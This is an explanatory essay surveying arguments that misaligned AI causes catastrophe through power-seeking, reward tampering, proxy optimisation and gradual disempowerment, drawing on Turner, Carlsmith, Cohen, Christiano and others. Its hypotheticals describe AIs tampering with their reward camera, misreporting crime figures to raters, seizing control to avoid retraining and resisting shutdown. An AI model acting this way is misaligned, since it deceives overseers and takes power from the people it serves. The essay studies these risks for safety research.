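One objection to the claim about human control is that human values are complicated, so some small change might ruin the future for us even while we were in charge of it. Turner responds by separating two kinds of catastrophe. A *value-specific* catastrophe is bad only for agents with particular values. For example, a single tied shoe is catastrophic for an agent that cares only about universes where nobody has ever tied a shoe. An *objective* catastrophe destroys the ability of many different agents to get what they want. Turner compares it to breaking a fish tank, which makes the tank useless to fish even if there are none in it.

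Turner thinks most human catastrophes are objective, because people with energy, time and skill can usually make something good out of their situation, and a bad event in one place doesn't stop them from improving things elsewhere. The commenter Martín Soto objected that people treat some past events, such as the Holocaust, as a permanent loss that later good may never outweigh. That seems right about how people value history, but it doesn't affect the conjecture much, because attainable utility measures what people can still achieve.

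If the conjecture is true, much of the alignment problem is about who holds power. Turner quotes the researcher Jessica Taylor, who expected most of the problem to be keeping the long-term balance of power in humanity's favor. An AI might then be safe enough even if it understood our values poorly, as long as it reliably gathered resources for us and left us in charge of them.

Turner uses the word "tend" to allow for several exceptions. If the best way to achieve a goal is to do nothing, the goal is unaligned but harmless. An "evil" goal that values hurting people leads to catastrophe because of the desire to hurt people, not because power is useful. And an AI that mismanaged a power grid could set off a nuclear war without seeking anything.

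### What "because of" leaves open

The conjecture doesn't imply that there would be no catastrophe without power-seeking, though it is easy to read it that way. Joe Collman, another commenter, showed this with an analogy. People teleported to the moon tend to die because they lack oxygen, but even with oxygen they would die from the lack of air pressure. Similarly, faulty goals might tend to cause catastrophe because of power-seeking and still cause it by some other means without it. Collman suggested stating outright what Turner seemed to mean, which is that for goals that aren't evil, if the optimal policy is catastrophic, power-seeking is the reason.

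The smile maximizer fits that stronger wording poorly. Its goal isn't evil, since it places no value on harm, but the goal is about people's faces, so people would suffer even if the AI had no reason to seek more power. Turner's claim about why agents take control from us fits a paperclip maximizer much better. Many of the goals companies give AI systems are also about people, such as keeping users engaged or patients calm. The smile maximizer would normally have to acquire power first, so it doesn't refute Turner's conjecture as a claim about what usually happens. But it suggests that removing the incentive to seek power would leave some very bad goals in place.

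Charlie Steiner raised a different problem. He argued that an AI pursuing its own goal while avoiding objective catastrophes would still have an incentive to dethrone humans, and might do nearly the worst thing to us that didn't count as objective. For example, it could leave the Earth's forests, mines and power stations intact, and so useful to almost any agent, but stop letting people decide what to do with them. Turner replied that the concept was meant to help people think, and that nobody should give it to an AI as something to optimize. That answers Steiner as far as Turner's own plans go. But the example still matters for anyone who would measure safety by how much damage an AI does to the world, because people can lose control of a world that is otherwise intact.

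Catastrophes also differ in severity. Andrew Jacob Sauer pointed out that Turner's definition puts an asteroid strike in the same category as an AI that wants to make people suffer, although the second could be far worse. Sauer wrote that if somebody was about to release such an AI and you had a paperclip maximizer in a box, you should let the paperclip maximizer out, even though that makes a catastrophe certain. Turner agreed. So power-seeking may not explain the worst catastrophes, even if it explains most of them.

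### How a reward becomes a reason to want power

Carlsmith and Turner both assume that an AI with a faulty goal would have a use for a great deal of power. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne (*AI Magazine*, 2022) tried to show why this would be true of reinforcement learning agents, a very common kind of AI that learns from experience which actions bring it reward. Cohen and Hutter explained the argument to general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for The Conversation.

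In one thought experiment, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is the number the camera records. The box is always right, so nobody has chosen a bad measure.

The agent's experience fits two explanations, though. Its reward might match the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The two numbers have never differed, so the agent has no strong reason to rule out either explanation. It can test which is right by writing a different number on paper and holding it in front of the camera. When it does, it gets the reward for the number on the paper. From then on it tries to maximize the number the camera sees, and the state of the world matters to it only as far as it affects the camera.

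An agent that only taped a "1" to its camera would be useless but not dangerous. The danger comes from the agent wanting the camera to record a 1 forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans could damage the camera, and more energy can always reduce that risk a little further. The agent would therefore compete with us for all the energy on Earth and use it to fortify the camera. As the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* explains, we would have no energy left for things like growing food.

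How strongly the agent wants the fortress depends on how much it values future reward. Suppose a working camera gives it one unit of reward a day, and the agent can use energy to lower the daily chance of permanently losing the camera. The table compares an agent that values all future days equally with one that values each day 1% less than the day before.

| Daily chance of losing the camera | Expected reward, all days equal | Expected reward, each day worth 1% less |
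|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 91.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 99.0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 99.9 |

For the patient agent, making the camera ten times safer is always worth ten times as much reward, so it should never stop building. The impatient agent can never expect a reward of more than 100, and it can already expect 91 before it builds anything. It might still put up a wall, but it would not gain much by fighting humanity for the rest of the energy.

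Cohen and his colleagues make quite a few assumptions, though they call them plausible. The agent must be able to interfere with its own feedback and must plan over the long term. It must not have strong built-in beliefs about which explanation of its reward is correct, and it must be rational enough to test the explanations when testing takes little effort. Gaining that much power must be possible, and the agent must be able to beat humans in a direct contest. Cohen and his colleagues hope researchers will find designs that violate one of these assumptions, and they suggest that governments might ban agents that use a lot of computation to plan far ahead where people are present.

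Other work on reward gives some reason to doubt that this outcome is inevitable. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, in *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, study when an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward, which implies that the incentive depends on the design. *Reward Function Design* suggests that human social instincts come from something like a reward function and yet don't turn most of us into ruthless power-seekers. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses a more basic doubt about whether trained models aim at reward at all. If training only strengthens habits that earned reward, a model might do its job well without having any goal that involves the camera.

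If the assumptions hold, this is among the purest cases of harm through acquired power that anyone has described. The goal is for a camera to register a number, which hurts nobody, but people die because of the energy the agent takes to protect that reading. Even a perfect measure wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because the agent can come to pursue the signal instead of what the signal measures.

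### A single act that nobody can undo

Carlsmith's case against worrying about other kinds of misalignment relies on people having time to respond, which some harms don't allow. Suppose that town B in his grid example contains a military early-warning station. During a storm the AI cuts off the town's electricity, as its faulty objective requires, and officers who have lost their radar conclude that an attack has begun. This is one way the grid in Turner's example could trigger a nuclear war. The AI has used only the power people gave it and won't resist when engineers come to remove it in the morning, but the war may have started by then.

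An AI in charge of an automated biology lab might similarly release a dangerous virus because its objective rewarded speed but not containment. The virus would spread without further help from the AI. Carlsmith is right that a virus can't plan, but it could still cause a catastrophe if it spread faster than people could make a vaccine.

Even a goal of doing nothing might not be as safe as Turner suggests. A commenter called Pattern gave the example of a system that protects the Earth from asteroids. Giving it a goal of inaction, or shutting it down at a critical moment, could be catastrophic, but only because everybody was relying on it.

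So Carlsmith's argument can't be a strict rule. Without power-seeking, the harm an AI can do is limited by the power people have given it, but that limit offers little protection if they give it control over something that can kill billions in one step. It would be strange, though, to give such control to a system with a poorly tested goal without any human check. Power-seeking also affects what happens after a disaster. A nuclear war or a pandemic would probably leave survivors, who could try to rebuild. An AI that didn't seek power wouldn't try to stop them, but one that had killed people in order to take control would have strong reason to keep the survivors from taking it back. A vast disaster is therefore considerably more likely to become permanent if the AI that caused it seeks power.

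### When seeking power is worth it

Another objection to Carlsmith's argument is that even very capable systems with faulty goals may generally not seek power. Carlsmith's own example of a clever planner that never considers taking control is a much more capable version of the grid AI. Training might produce such a planner, because developers will presumably punish any power-seeking they can see.

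Carlsmith calls this "a delicate dance". The AI can see that more power would help, but its planning has to keep skipping over that option. People do something similar with murder, which most of us rarely consider as a way to solve our problems. But murder would be a bad plan for most people, because they object to it and would probably go to prison. Carlsmith expects that people who repeatedly stood to gain from murder would think of it more often. Alternatively, the AI could consider plans for gaining power and reject them because its goals count strongly against unintended power, though building such an AI may be about as hard as giving it good goals.

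Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) sets out more carefully what has to be true for an AI to rationally try to take over the world, and sorts these conditions into three groups.

*Agency.* The AI must be able to plan, and planning must drive what it does. A language model might be able to write an excellent plan without using planning to choose its own words. The AI must also stick to its plan, and the plans it considers must include ones for taking over.

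An AI has a reason to seek power only if it cares at least a little about causing some outcome in the world, and over a long enough period. For example, conquering the world won't help an AI get you coffee within five minutes if the conquest would take longer than that.

*Incentives.* Its best plan for taking over must look better to it than the best thing it could do otherwise. Carlsmith assumes a rough expected-value calculation, which comes to something like this:

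p × (V − C) + (1 − p) × F > B

Here p is the AI's estimate of its chance of success, and V is how much it values the world it would then control. C is how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing. F is the value of trying and failing, and B is the value of its best alternative.

Suppose the grid AI assigns a value of 90 to running the grid as it does now, 100 to running it with nobody able to interfere, and 0 to trying to seize control and failing. If it has no objection to the means, it should try only if its chance of success is above 90%. If it dislikes lying to the engineers enough to take 5 off the value of success, it needs a chance of almost 95%. If that dislike takes off 10 or more, even certain success isn't worth it.

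Now suppose the engineers have noticed the blackouts in town B and will retrain the AI next week. Carrying on quietly is then worth perhaps only 10 to the AI, so if it doesn't mind lying, it should make its attempt whenever its chance of success is above 10%. This is a problem for Carlsmith's earlier argument, which relies on people correcting a faulty system before things get too bad, because the prospect of correction can itself give an AI that understands its situation the reason to seek power.

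Carlsmith returned to these conditions in a 2025 essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, admitting that some of his earlier work had left instrumental convergence too vague. He argues that showing an AI has *some* incentive to seek power isn't enough, because everything else it wants and all its options also matter. He thinks AI agents already meet many of the conditions on agency and goals. Long time horizons are less certain, since many useful tasks are short, but people will also want help with growing a company over five years or managing a retirement fund. He finds the argument about incentives much less clear, even for superintelligent systems.

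The classic arguments avoid most of this difficulty by imagining an AI so strong that it can take over with almost no effort or sacrifice. With p close to 1, failure hardly matters. With many different ways to take over, the AI can probably find one that doesn't involve anything it dislikes. Then even a very slight preference for being in charge is enough. This is how Bostrom can have an AI conquer the world to make sure of its paperclips. Carlsmith finds that example silly but instructive. He imagines someone who wants to make one paperclip and also to spend the next week with their family. If taking over the world meant a month away hacking and building, they would stay at home and accept being slightly less sure about the paperclip. The kind of takeover matters too. Someone might like to be handed a peaceful kingdom, but not want one they could get only by destroying it with nuclear weapons.

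Carlsmith still thinks a single AI with that kind of advantage is disturbingly plausible if progress is very fast, although other strong AI systems might help keep it in check. But relying on them creates its own risk, since they could join forces or each decide to stop working for us. He thinks it will be much harder to avoid a situation in which humanity stays in control only because AI systems choose not to seek power or because our restrictions on them keep working.

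### Whether AI systems have single goals at all

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, objects to this style of argument. He describes the pessimists as arguing, roughly, that an AI trained on a wide variety of tasks will learn to seek power everywhere, including in the real world, because gaining power helps with most of those tasks. Amodei thinks they mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof, and in particular that they assume AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it by whatever means work best.

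According to Amodei, Anthropic's research shows that models pick up a huge range of humanlike motivations, or personas, from the human writing they learn from. Later training mostly selects among these personas instead of installing a new goal. It can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to work out the means. In terms of Carlsmith's conditions, such training could give a model a strong dislike of certain methods, or stop planning from driving much of its behavior.

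Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On the Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei's description was a straw man. He argued that power is useful for any goal it doesn't directly contradict, including a complicated set of goals, and especially useful to an agent that isn't yet sure what it will want. He also denied that an AI has to judge everything by its results to seek power, since a virtuous agent could decide that growing more powerful was a good thing to do. He expects a sufficiently advanced AI to "get over" its psychological complexity, much as people do when they become very good at something.

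A commenter on Mowshowitz's post quotes Yudkowsky's shorter answer, which is that writers used an AI that wants one thing because it is easier to explain. He says an AI that wants paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would give exactly the same result. The commenter adds that if an AI is satisfied with a million staples but never has enough paperclips, nearly everything in the universe still ends up as paperclips. However, the commenter thinks Amodei described the pessimists' view fairly and was wrong only to call it a hidden assumption, since they had argued for it at length.

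Yudkowsky's answer works for goals like making staples, which give an AI one more use for the same resources. It works less well for the person who wanted a paperclip and a week with their family, because the second wish was a reason not to take over. So the number of goals probably matters less than whether any of them gives the AI a strong reason not to seek power. Amodei's personas might include such motives because human writing is full of them, though it also depicts many tyrants.

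People still dispute whether such motives would survive as AI systems become more capable. A coding agent might understand an argument that ruling the world would help it finish its program and still go back to writing code, because training shaped it to write code rather than to maximize the chance that the program gets finished. Mowshowitz would expect that to change in a much stronger agent. Even if it didn't, someone else could build an agent that acted on the argument, and that agent might outcompete the others.

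Amodei still defends what he calls a more moderate version of the worry, in which AI systems develop all sorts of strange behaviors, and some turn out to be persistent, coherent and destructive. A model might learn from science fiction that AIs rebel. It might decide that humans deserve extermination because they eat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game that it can win only by killing all the other players. Amodei says none of these states is exactly power-seeking, though he thinks a model could also turn out power-hungry simply because of its personality.

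Scenarios in which a model thinks it is playing a game are among the few proposed routes to extinction that don't begin with an AI wanting power for some further purpose. Still, the model would need some way to kill several billion people, and would have to acquire one if nobody had given it one.

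## The argument that a bad objective can be enough without a seizure of power

Carlsmith expects people to correct a faulty AI system that doesn't seek power, because they will see the damage and can still switch the system off. But some faulty objectives might stop people from seeing the damage. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines AI systems that do well on everything people measure while the things people care about get worse. He doubts that a catastrophe would look like a malicious machine taking its makers by surprise, and instead describes a slow failure, "going out with a whimper", and a sudden one, "going out with a bang". Both assume that researchers fail to solve *intent alignment*, which means getting an AI to try to do what its operators want.

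### Getting what you measure

To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob and search it for whatever would sway him. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick test shows whether you helped, so you have to understand the problem. Christiano thinks machine learning will widen this gap in difficulty, since training tries a huge number of strategies and keeps the ones that score well. Many institutions already favor goals that are easy to measure, and AI would strengthen that tendency.

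One of Christiano's examples is a police force that lowers reported crime as a proxy for preventing crime. He describes it only briefly, but suppose a city puts an AI system in charge of patrols, the emergency phone line and the website where people report crimes. At first the system sends officers to the streets with the most burglaries, and burglaries fall. Once the easy gains run out, it lowers the number of reports further by lengthening hold times and making the forms more confusing. The city notices and adds a survey of how safe people feel, so the system learns to make people feel safe. Christiano expects such repairs to work for a while, until the arrangement becomes too complicated for people to work out the repairs themselves. They then use more AI to do the repairs, and again choose it by its measurable results.

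Something similar has happened without AI. US police departments use a management system called CompStat to track crime and police activity, and its figures affect officers' promotions and pay. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, writes that CompStat made cities much safer at first, but that officers later left many crimes out of the records or misreported them. One year, New York's reported crime was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that crime was down only about 40%. If both figures are right, for every 100 crimes the city once recorded, about 60 were still happening but only 20 were being recorded. These numbers are rough because they come from a podcast.

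Clarke thinks that people caught the officers because human institutions are fairly easy to understand, and that tampering by an AI might be harder to catch. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that AI systems are easier to inspect than people are, so replacing officers with AI one by one need not make a department harder to understand. Another commenter pointed out that you can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page, but it's much harder to learn why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post. Shah accepted that an AI replacing a whole institution would probably be harder to understand than the institution, but thought that by then it would be too late to prevent the failure anyway.

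In Carlsmith's electrical grid example, people in town B know that their lights are off, whatever the AI's objective is. The police system's objective, however, is defined by the same reports the city would use to notice that something was wrong, so suppressing reports both achieves the objective and hides the fault. The system can do this with only the controls the city gave it and without a plan for keeping power. The residents still lose some of their ability to influence what happens to them, so the direct harm causes a degree of disempowerment.

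Christiano imagines the same thing happening across society. Companies profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors who want to do good with their money are surrounded by advisers who only make them feel that they have. Because people really are getting richer, they may never all agree that things have gone wrong. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Eventually, human reasoning can't compete with manipulation that keeps improving by trial and error, and people lose any real influence over where society is heading.

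### Systems that want influence

The sudden failure starts with AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Christiano points out that such a system would do well in training, because pleasing the trainers is a good way to get influence. If people then give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, they may only be selecting systems that are good at seeming nice. He doesn't know how often this would happen, but finds it very plausible that it would happen by default. One reason for hope is that training changes systems gradually, and might make them roughly decent before they are clever enough to benefit from seeking influence.

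An influence-seeking police system would also lower reported crime at first, because this would earn it trust and a bigger budget. When the city discovered what it had been doing and tried to remove it, the system would seize resources and defend itself. Christiano thinks the final catastrophe would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when one automated system's failure sets off others. It could also be bloodless, for example if generals gave an order and their automated army ignored it.

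Christiano sees no clear distinction between a system whose proxy no longer tracks the intended goal and one that was never pursuing the proxy. The two failures can also overlap. A system whose only goal was low crime figures would have some reason to resist removal, since an honest replacement would report higher figures. Carl Shulman, who commented on the post, complained that its wording leads readers to think no robot armies are involved. He thinks AI systems would end up controlling the world's military force in the slow story too, and that humanity couldn't win a fight against them even if it united.

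### Ngo's doubts about the slow story

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argued in 2021 that such an extraordinary claim needed far more evidence than anyone had given. New technologies usually do more good than harm, and people usually try to stop the harmful uses. Google's search engine mostly optimizes for things that are easy to measure, yet it has made information much easier to find.

Ngo mainly objected that a narrow system trained on crime figures couldn't stop every survey and study from revealing the true crime rate, because that would take general reasoning and plans lasting months or years. A system that could do this over people's objections would closely resemble the misaligned, power-seeking agent of the usual arguments. It should also be easier to give such a system a vague goal like keeping people safe, just as people can follow vague instructions.

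Ngo also doubted that competition would force anyone to hand over so much control. The biggest technology companies have plenty of spare cash, and governments already regulate banks and hospitals to prevent much smaller risks. He thought politicians gave too little weight to measurable results. He saw no reason why millions of AI systems with different simple goals would push in the same direction instead of mostly canceling out.

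Christiano replied that he had never meant narrow systems or ones that weren't agents. The systems in his slow story understand the world in detail and know what they are doing, but their developers don't understand them and work by trial and error, because they can only keep the systems whose results look good. His story also didn't require fiercer competition, because organizations that pursued measurable goals would come to control more of the world's resources as those goals became easier to achieve. He agreed that AI could benefit people enormously, but he expected human reasoning, which is now almost the only thing that steers the future, to lose influence.

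The remaining disagreement was largely about what an AI learns from short tasks when people later give it long ones. Ngo pointed out that reducing reported crime over 100 minutes has very little to do with reducing it over ten years. He therefore expected the AI to learn something more general, like "follow instructions", which doesn't favor measurable goals. Christiano thought it might just as naturally learn to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. The AI would behave in much the same way whichever it learned, until it could fool that person.

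Ngo answered that thousands of people might spend years studying a powerful system after its release, and that the AI would have had no practice at fooling them. Christiano expected developers to look for training methods whose systems also did well in those studies. He compared this to training an AI on how people rate its work after a week and checking it against their ratings after a year, when what matters is how they would rate it after a hundred years.

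By the end, Ngo was much more sympathetic to the argument and added a note to his post saying he no longer fully endorsed his criticism of the slow story. Christiano conceded that parts of the story were probably unrealistic. He also thought the slow decline might end abruptly, when people tried to replace the AI systems and failed.

I think Ngo's point about capability still holds. Christiano avoids it by assuming the systems are general and able to plan far ahead, but Carlsmith expects such systems to seek power. So the slow story probably involves power-seeking eventually, even if a great deal goes wrong before then.

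### Why the damage might be permanent

The slow story doesn't have AI systems killing everyone, so it is an existential catastrophe only if humanity gets stuck. Clarke suggests five reasons why that might happen:

- Short-term pressure. A police chief who gives up the AI will probably see reported crime rise, and may lose the job, even if all the chiefs would be better off giving it up together.
- Capture of regulators. People who profit from the systems will pay to protect them. Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the US government while regulators were trying to bring in new rules in 2019.
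- Ambiguity. Nearly every clear figure improves, because the systems optimize for those figures. Critics may have nothing to set against them except a vague sense that life could be better.
- Dependence and lost skills. If researchers found that using electricity would eventually make the future worse, we would hardly give it up. And once AI does most of the work of doctors and lawyers, most medical and law schools may close.
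- Opposition from the AI systems. Switching off the police system would make its figures worse, so it has a reason to prevent this.

Clarke expects that pressure, capture and ambiguity would mainly delay a repair, while dependence and opposition would make the damage permanent. Shah agrees that dependence and opposition matter most. The form opposition takes depends on how far ahead a system plans. A police AI designed only to minimize the complaints received before the end of the day might offer better protection to people who don't complain, but it wouldn't run a long campaign to convince people that complaining is useless.

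A later commenter argued that none of these reasons could plausibly make misaligned AI an existential catastrophe unless the AI sought power. Depending on AI is different from depending on a *faulty* AI. Banning social media would be very hard, but YouTube was able to change its recommendation algorithm, which started out maximizing clicks, to learn from human feedback. Pressure and ambiguity might delay a repair, but there is no obvious reason for them to get much worse over hundreds of years. If companies block the repair because they have bad values, better-aligned AI wouldn't help much. The remaining obstacle is opposition from the AI systems, which is a form of power-seeking. Another commenter agreed that power-seeking was the main way the problem would become permanent.

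This objection is strong, but the YouTube example favors it. YouTube's engineers could tell that clicks were a poor measure, and they still understood the system well enough to change it. In the slow story, people lose those abilities. Christiano says in his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that in the most likely scenarios very few humans understand the most important domains. A repair could then remain possible for a very long time without anyone knowing what to repair.

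Clarke's historical examples also point in different directions. Farming may have made people less healthy for thousands of years, although researchers dispute some of the evidence. Communities couldn't easily return to hunting and gathering because their populations had grown too large and they had probably lost some of the skills. This suggests that dependence can last a very long time without anyone planning it. But farming also spread because farmers had the numbers and weapons to displace their neighbors. In New Zealand, Māori tribes at first gained from trade with the British, and each needed guns because its rivals were buying them. The British later broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. Shah thought this example, which ends with one side taking power from the other, was quite close to how he would expect an AI failure to happen.

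It's also unclear how bad a permanent version of the slow story would be. Clarke's possibilities range from gradual human extinction to a world much better than ours that still doesn't use all of the universe's potential. Donald Hobson, a commenter, expected the worst from any measurable goal that an AI pursued hard enough. A police AI could reduce crime by cleaning up lead pollution or by rewiring people's brains so that they never break the law, and Hobson saw no sharp line between the two. Rewiring everyone's brain would take roughly as much power as freezing everyone's face in a smile.

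### Deception without a plan for power

In 2022, members of Google DeepMind's safety team reviewed the main arguments for existential risk from misaligned AI. They sorted the arguments by technical cause, either specification gaming or goal misgeneralization, and by path to catastrophe, either an AI that seeks power or interacting systems that people depend on and can't easily stop using. The team's preferred account combined both causes with a power-seeking AI.

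John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, was surprised that people found this more likely than Christiano's slow story. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated kinds of output more common. If an output gets a high rating by fooling people, training reinforces it just as it would reinforce an honest output with the same rating.

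Suppose officials rate the police system's weekly reports and prefer the ones with fewer unsolved burglaries. Reports that leave out some burglaries will tend to get higher ratings, even if the system never considers whether the officials might switch it off. Wentworth argued that a story without long-term planning or a desire for power could still end in disaster, and that we should normally give more probability to a story with fewer assumptions.

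Shah replied that the story with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens", which doesn't help prevent it. He wanted a story that covered much of the probability and also suggested where to intervene. He guessed the odds were about 20 to 1 that an existential catastrophe from misalignment, if it happened, would involve explicit deception. That would be useful to know, because an AI engaged in explicit deception knows it is doing something its designers didn't intend, and researchers might find a way to extract that knowledge. He gave these odds in a comment, and they don't measure how likely a catastrophe is.

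Deception and power-seeking are different, so the odds of one aren't the odds of the other. Deceiving people means leading them to believe something false, while seeking power means trying to gain or keep control or resources. The police system that leaves out burglaries deceives officials, but it may be seeking only a good rating. A trading system that openly bought every power station in the country would gain a lot of power without deceiving anyone. The two often occur together, because a system that seeks control people wouldn't give it has a reason to hide that goal. But evidence that training produces deception isn't yet evidence that it produces a desire for control.

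Another commenter asked whether deception alone could cause an existential catastrophe. A language model that lied to everyone it talked to would deceive many people without working toward any goal. Wentworth answered that companies will let AI run most things because it's profitable, and that some of those systems will deceive people in ways that gain power, whether or not they intend to. He argued that these systems will tend to make more money and spread. His argument therefore still involves power-seeking, but it comes from competition between companies and doesn't require an AI that plans to take over.

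Shah thought the main way to change his mind would be to convince him that catastrophes would still be likely if researchers had solved the problem of explicit deception. Wentworth thought the disagreement probably depended on two things, one of which was how capable an AI would have to be to disempower humanity. He thought the level needed was fairly low, perhaps an AI as far above a very gifted person in intelligence as that person is above someone well below average, provided it was cheap to copy. Shah roughly agreed but didn't see why this mattered to their disagreement.

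The other was what deception would look like inside a model. People often deceive others by first fooling themselves, and they behave better, without deciding to, when someone is watching. Wentworth expected AI systems to pick up habits like these, which might not show up as thoughts about deceiving anyone. Shah thought researchers could still reasonably hope to detect them. He suggested counting as explicit deception any case in which the system at some point computes a reason to prefer the deceptive action, and Wentworth basically agreed. Many of the catastrophes Wentworth had in mind would probably meet that broad definition. Shah's odds are therefore even weaker evidence about whether the AI would be seeking power.

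### Handing power over a little at a time

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues also imagine an economy that AI mostly runs, but their argument doesn't require any AI system to have a faulty objective. They ask why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues think the more important reason is that these institutions can't work without people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labor and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so businesses need people as both workers and customers.

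Governments need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States that live mainly on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits. Even a dictator needs human police, who can refuse an order to break up a peaceful protest, while an automated police force might carry out every order.

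Companies that insist on human oversight will lose business to those that don't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. The process could start before AI can do the work, because people have less reason to learn a skill they expect AI to take over. Using one institution to repair another can also backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, people can buy things again, but their income now comes from a government that no longer depends on them.

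The outcome might be a rich society in which people have little say. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to extinction.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *accumulative* account of existential risk, also from 2025, ends in a crash rather than a slow drift. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), Kasirzadeh expects many smaller harms to build up and reinforce each other. These harms include manipulation by AI assistants, cyberattacks and biological threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations. Together they weaken the systems society relies on, until a chain of failures leads to an irreversible collapse.

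Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, welcomes the attention to society in both accounts but thinks they leave out much of how societies behave. Both include feedback that makes things worse but neglect feedback that would slow the decline. People also react to what they believe a technology will do. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. Similarly, fear of losing control to AI could produce political movements and open conflict long before anyone had lost control.

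This is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion, and that AI surveillance could stop protests before they had much effect. But this answer is strongest late in the process. Early on, most people still have jobs they can refuse to do and votes that count, so a movement that started then might succeed. Jedlička, though, thinks the struggle over AI could itself cause some of the worst disruption, and doesn't treat conflict as a safeguard.

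### Direct harm, acquired power or something else

In Christiano's slow story, the harm is mostly direct. The AI systems have faulty objectives, and people suffer because the systems achieve them. The story becomes one of harm through acquired power once a system acts to stop people from replacing it.

Some of the harms in Kasirzadeh's account, such as government surveillance or a criminal's cyberattack, don't require a faulty objective, because people may be using the AI exactly as they intend. It seems best to treat the account as describing how many kinds of harm could add up to a catastrophe.

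I think it is clearer to treat gradual disempowerment as a third kind of harm, separate from direct harm and harm through seized power, because people grant the power themselves and every AI system might do what its owners asked. It could also be described as direct harm on an enormous scale, caused by an economy with a faulty objective, since the economy rewards profit whether or not people benefit. Kulveit and colleagues come close to this description when they call economies and states aligned or misaligned. It fits less well, though, because nobody designed the economy to pursue a goal and then misstated that goal.

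The difference would matter if people tried to take back control by ordering the AI systems to stop. An AI that had seized power would refuse. The police system would obey if it hadn't yet begun to defend itself, and the city could start measuring how much crime it actually had. In a gradually disempowered society, the systems might obey too, but stopping them could also shut down food deliveries and hospitals, and a country that gave the order alone would fall behind its rivals.

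## Mathematical models of the two failures

Researchers have modeled both failures mathematically, though usually in separate papers. In models of direct harm, an AI moves limited resources toward a goal that leaves something out. In models of acquired power, an agent chooses between positions that leave it more or less able to achieve its goals. A proof can show which assumptions lead to a bad outcome, but not that those assumptions hold for real AI systems.

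### A goal that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of attributes that people want more of, such as health or beauty. *Utility*, a number for how good the world is, goes up whenever any attribute goes up. But resources are limited, so past some point nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum.

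In the model, a human can change the world only by giving an AI an objective. Listing every attribute would be too hard, so the human uses a proxy objective that depends on only some of them. The AI then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the resources allow. The basic model includes no deception or struggle for control.

The example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the space on their screens. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximize revenue and engagement.

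Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The squares already add up to 100, so the system can raise the first pair only by lowering the second.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy is useful at first, because the service starts with very little revenue and can give up some diversity without much harm. After the halfway point, each further gain in revenue is worth less than the diversity lost to get it. Someone who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement throughout.

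Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. This is because if any diversity were left, the system could give up a little more of it and use the freed resources to raise revenue, so the process would not yet have settled down.

In this example, users end up only slightly worse off than they began. A second theorem covers when a partial goal leads to ruin, and it has two conditions:

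- Nobody can keep changing the world in one direction forever without either running out of resources or making utility fall below any level you choose. This is often true when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before, or costs more.
- At least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall low enough.

If both conditions hold, the AI will eventually push utility below any level you name, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever method the AI uses. Formally, the first condition is that, for every level *u*, the feasible states with utility of at least *u* form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that the set includes its edges and doesn't stretch off to infinity.

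### Keeping the human involved

One remedy is to make the AI leave everything outside the proxy unchanged, so that any rise in the proxy is a real improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that such an AI would be hard to build, since it would have to avoid disturbing many things that nobody had listed.

Another remedy is to let the human check on the AI at regular intervals and switch it off or give it a new proxy. In the worst case this achieves nothing. The AI might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone could react, so the human's safest choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* AI, which never wastes resources and reduces one attribute only to increase another that is in the proxy.

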